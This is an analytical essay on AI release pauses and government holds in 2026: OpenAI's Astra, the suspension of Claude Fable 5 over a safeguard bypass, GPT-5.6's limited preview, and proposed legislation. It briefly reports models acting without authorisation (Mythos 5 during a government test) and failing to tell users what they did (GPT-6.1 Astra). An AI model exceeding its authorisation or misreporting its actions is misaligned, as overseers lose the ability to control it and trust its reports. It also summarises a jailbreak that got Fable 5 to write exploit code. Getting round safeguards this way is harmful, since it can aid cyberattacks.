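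OpenAI's Astra came closer to triggering a full halt. By 10 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, and it unveiled the model the same month.

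The framework therefore probably delayed OpenAI by some weeks, but two facts make the case less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in at Hugging Face as a second reason for the new precautions, and the break-in alone might have been enough to prompt them. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while Astra was testing it. The changes it announced were stricter, but a company that can change its rules in the middle of a case could also loosen them.

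In the other prominent delays of 2026, the companies cited no clause:

- Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved Mythos 5 acting without authorisation during a government test.
- OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026)). Neither is one of the three capabilities that trigger the framework.
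- Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called this a proactive step, which no incident had prompted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Nolan too describes a pause in releasing the next one, but WPXI mentions only the delay in training.

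Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview was also voluntary, since the company has no threshold for hacking. Developers have thus chosen to wait more often than their clauses have required them to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals, customers and governments can plan around a rule much more easily than around a chief executive's judgement.

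To show that a clause delayed a release, an investigator would need a release date set before the model was tested, a dated finding that the model had crossed the threshold, and a decision that cites the clause. Records of an internal dispute would help most. If some managers argued for release and lost because of the policy, the company would probably have gone ahead had the policy not existed. Investigators could also look for an unusual number of models rated just below a threshold, which would suggest that the clause affected the ratings more than the releases.

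A pause clause could be useful even if it never delays a release. A developer that expects to reach a threshold may prepare its safeguards early and release on time, as Anthropic did with the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could partly check whether the clauses have this effect if they saw release calendars and drafts of risk assessments. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, which it could do without ever postponing a model.

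## Government power to hold a release back

Pause clauses let the developer decide whether to wait, but a government hold can stop even a company that would rather race its competitors. In June 2026 the US government used this power twice within two weeks, first on a model that was already public and then on one that was about to be released.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for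 everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor.

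Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company argued that if the government recalled every model whose safeguards had a narrow bypass, developers could hardly release anything, because no known safeguard is perfect. It did not object to the power itself. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

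Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Attackers who wanted only these abilities therefore lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they do not address the best argument for the order. Fable 5 contains the abilities of Mythos 5, so a broader bypass could have given them to anyone. Nobody had found one, though Anthropic thinks someone probably will eventually.

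### An export order for a hosted model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that BIS had not needed other departments' approval to send this one (S&P Global, 2026).

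It is unclear whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive a model's answers but never its weights or code, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although its order covered foreigners from every country. The department could argue that rivals can use a model's answers to copy the model. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse engineer with enough effort.

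Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, but notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on its legal basis.

Using export law also made the order badly targeted, because it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they are attackers. Rozenshtein warns that controls on the weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from repairing the problem that worries the government. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took the best defensive tool, Mythos 5, away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. Only some US organisations got it back on 26 June.

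### What the suspension achieved and cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the suspension only slightly improved safeguards that were already strong.

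Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would be based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable bypass would score low on the first measure. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have argued about the bypass's score instead of whether it mattered at all.

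Anthropic used the time, but it may not have needed to shut Fable 5 down to do so. It can change a hosted model's safeguards for all users at once, so it could have blocked nearly all security work for two weeks and left the model available for everything else. Sacks and the company disagree about whether it would have done enough without an order.

Neither the government nor Anthropic has published an estimate of the harm the suspension caused. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 to 19 days, and users could switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If, for illustration, Fable 5 provided 10 more units of benefit a year than the older models, users lost about half a unit, not counting the disruption. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that called Fable 5, reroute it and check that they were allowed to use the replacement. A hold before launch avoids this disruption. A sudden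 recall may also make businesses reluctant to rely on the next new model, even after the recalled one returns.

The government did worse at making its criteria known. Companies did not know in advance what kind of bypass would lead to a recall, and they could not have prepared to meet the conditions for ending one because officials were inconsistent about them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said, when the suspension began, that Fable 5 had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security. But *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for commitments from Anthropic.

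Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this order an arbitrary form of licensing. It also notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the administration's motives hard to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

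### GPT-5.6's limited preview

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, started with about 20 partners the next day, and opened the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

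According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated the model during those days, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. Nobody lost a model they already relied on. But outsiders would need to know what the concerns were, and what OpenAI changed in response, to judge whether they justified the wait.

The criteria were no clearer than they had been for Fable 5. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary review for models above a threshold. Both holds began before that deadline. The deadline has now passed, but a classified threshold is of little use to a developer unless officials share it.

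The executive order makes review voluntary and does not authorise compulsory licensing, but companies are under pressure to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS can limit a model if they do not follow the order's process. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it agreed to cooperate while Fable 5 was still switched off.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. Altman's own objection was narrower. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The distinction matters for society as well as for OpenAI's sales, because testing a model can protect everyone, while choosing its first 20 users also gives those companies an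 advantage over their competitors.

Most other reported delays in 2026, including Anthropic's in November, were companies' own decisions, but quieter government holds are possible. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

### Why regulators may wait too long

Officials who want to avoid blame have reason to give too little weight to the benefits of a release. If they approve a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital, everyone can see the mistake, but hardly anyone will know if they hold back a model that would have helped prevent such an attack.

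Suppose the model in the two-period example has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 20 percent. Releasing it now is worth 18 − 6 = 12 units to society, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 9. Now suppose a regulator counts all of the harm but only a share β of the benefits. It will wait whenever

9β > 18β − 6

that is, whenever β is below two thirds. A regulator that counts half of the benefits will wait, and society will lose 3 units. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a regulator that counts less than a third of the benefits will never approve the model, and society will lose all 12.

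Drug approval offers some evidence that this happens. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency was to meet review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs from this period that were later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss, so reviews before the change were probably too slow.

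Faster review is not necessarily better. The FDA got more staff as well as deadlines, and deadlines without the staff might only have produced worse reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed the finding.

The comparison with AI is also weak. A dangerous drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and stopping sales ends most new harm, whereas a dangerous AI model can harm people who never use it and cannot be recalled once published. Drug reviewers have results from patient trials, but no trial can show how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The number of people who took the drugs limited the losses that Philipson and colleagues measured, and the losses from AI may have no such limit.

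Other differences between AI and drugs make delay worse for AI. A drug can remain useful for decades, but a frontier model may have a better successor within months, so a three-month review can use up much of its time as the leading model. The developer can also keep using the model internally during the review, which widens the gap between the AI it has and the AI available to the public. A drug company gains no comparable power from a medicine awaiting approval.

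Not all regulators lean towards delay. Whether officials delay too much or too little depends on what they fear being blamed for. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, and has encouraged the industry to police itself. A government that hopes for growth before the next election may give too little weight to rare disasters. Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted to settle the Fable dispute quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI.

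### Three ways to design a review

Officials with open-ended discretion, as in both June holds, can stop a model for any reason and for as long as they like. They can respond to a danger that no rule covers, and attackers cannot study the criteria to find a way around them. But companies cannot plan, and biased or vindictive officials face few obstacles. The model stays unavailable until officials act, so those who are overworked or afraid of blame can block it by not deciding.

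A fixed review period with default approval reverses this, because the developer may release the model unless the regulator objects in time. The June executive order similarly limits early government access to 30 days, but it gives the government no power to approve or refuse a release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

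The right length for a review depends on what officials learn late in it. If a new model adds 10 units of benefit a year, delaying its release by 14, 30 or 90 days loses about 0.4, 0.8 or 2.5 units. Suppose the last 60 days of a 90-day review have a 1 percent chance of revealing a danger that a 30-day review would miss. Those days are worthwhile only if the danger would have done more than 164 units of harm, equal to more than 16 years of the model's additional benefits. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could do that much harm, but a slightly better office assistant could not.

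Default approval has two weaknesses. A company can answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline to pass, so the review period should start only once the evaluators have the access they need. An understaffed agency may also let a dangerous model through without examining it. The agency could still order changes to a hosted model after release. That would be too late for open weights, so requiring explicit approval makes more sense for them, though it would be too strict for hosted models.

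If a law includes published thresholds and a right of appeal, the regulator must show that a model exceeds a threshold. An early draft of a federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress takes this approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable danger of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model, which avoids the problem of multiple vetoes.

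Under such a law, the Commerce Department could not have suspended Fable 5 by private letter. It would have had to explain in court why a bypass that exposed abilities available elsewhere threatened a billion dollars in damage. That requirement would have been a useful check if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but it could have left the model available during the court case if Sacks was right. The standard is also hard to meet before release, because nobody has yet used the model to do harm. The company that drafted it had a clear interest in making another recall difficult.

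An appeal is of limited use if it takes longer than the hold, because a company that wins has still lost that time. One compromise is a short emergency hold that ends automatically after, say, two weeks unless the regulator shows a judge that the model meets a published standard for a longer hold. Officials could then act quickly on a new danger, but the hold could not become permanent through their inaction. Regulators could also cap use instead of forbidding it, as under an adaptive speed limit.

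### The proposals before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the June order, Anthropic's draft bill and the plan Amodei published on 30 November.

| Proposal | Who tests a model | How the government can stop a release | Notable feature |
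|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government, if the developer agrees | No power under the order | Threshold is classified |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | It can refuse approval | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block it | Covers internal use and the pace of progress |
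| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and registered outside evaluators | Commerce can ask a federal judge | States how much harm justifies a block |
| Amodei's plan | Agencies or licensed outsiders | Regulators can block it | A wait before new models help build the next ones |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace the administration's improvised approvals with a legal process, which would be an improvement even if the same models were approved. But under a licensing system, the government can also block a release by failing to act. The law's benefit would depend on whether it set deadlines and gave companies a way to challenge a refusal.

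The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes further. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping a model to itself. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but say its biggest problem is that most measures would take 18 months to start. If a leading developer releases a new flagship every three months, six generations would appear before then. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, so in its first 18 months the law would rely most on the kind of discretion that caused trouble in June.

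Amodei starts from the view that the danger of AI is not a fixed probability but depends on what developers and governments do. A delay can then be worthwhile if people use it to make models safer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the plan's five principles:

1. Frontier developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before release.
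2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

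The wait is a fixed review period before internal use, and it delays a developer most when a new model greatly speeds up research. If the model doubles the pace of research, a developer that works with its older model during a 90-day wait does half as much as it could have done. It could make up the lost work in 45 days with the new model. If the new model speeds up research by only 10 percent, the wait sets the developer back by about eight days. The rule therefore hardly slows ordinary progress but holds back a rapid cycle of self-improvement. It would be hard to enforce because a regulator would have to decide what "much more capable" means and which work counts as safety research.

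The fifth principle leaves even more undecided because Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Until an agency sets them, a developer would not know when it had to stop. Critics also think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright. Amodei considers a ban unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

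### Regulatory capture

When a leading company proposes rules for its own industry, critics may object that they will lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Safety tests, audits and legal reviews cost a large developer a small share of its revenue, but could keep a smaller rival out of the market. A block on models above a capability threshold could also prevent other companies from overtaking the leader.

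Amodei's plan partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's earlier framework, on which its draft bill builds, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The wait before internal use might hurt the leader most, since a rival could catch up during it. But a company about to reach the frontier would take on the full burden just as it began to compete. The draft bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, while Amodei's later plan would let states demand more than federal law does. Companies can support regulation in general and still oppose the parts that would burden them most.

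Companies can also capture regulators by supplying the expertise they rely on. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic offered staff and computing power to the government for testing. It is also working with companies including Amazon, one of its investors, to draft the scale for judging bypasses. Officials probably need this help, because few other people understand the models as well. They would be less prone to capture if they also had their own evaluators and published the reasons for their decisions, so that outsiders could see when they had just accepted a company's view.

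The government can have a financial interest too. When GPT-5.6 came out, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from approving its models and delaying its rivals'. Requiring an independent judge to review each hold would protect against both this conflict of interest and favouritism towards companies that please officials.

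### Whether governments should wait before regulating

Governments can also postpone regulation. The case for waiting resembles the case for postponing a model. Laws are hard to repeal, officials will know more in a few years, and the technology may change before a rule takes effect. If Congress had restricted every system more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's letter, the law would now apply to many ordinary chatbots. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In September, the heads of several leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as audits but leaves room for later regulation.

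But waiting preserves the government's options only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Developers may publish weights that nobody can recall, or build systems that are harder to supervise. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are already harder to oversee. Waiting can also leave a government too little time to prepare. If a law takes 18 months to implement and officials start only when they recognise a serious danger six months away, the law will take effect a year after the danger arrives.

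*Radical Optionality* replies that governments should keep their options open through preparations such as hiring experts, learning to test models and securing the legal power to act, without yet deciding how strictly to regulate. The June executive order does some of this by telling agencies to develop tests, recruit security specialists and coordinate the repair of software flaws. These steps have small downsides compared with blocking a useful model, and they remain useful if AI turns out to be safer than people fear.

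The Fable suspension supports this reply, because the government intervened even without a suitable law. It used export rules, which cut off defenders along with possible attackers. A government that puts off regulation may therefore end up restricting developers anyway, through hurried orders under laws written for other purposes.

Preparation can still do harm if officials misuse the powers it gives them. An extra option cannot hurt a decision-maker who weighs all the effects, but a government may ignore the benefits of a release or want to delay it to punish a critic. Congress could reduce that risk by publishing the criteria for using emergency powers and letting the powers expire after two years unless it renews them. Lawmakers would then have to review how officials had used the powers, and they could correct any mistakes in the original law.
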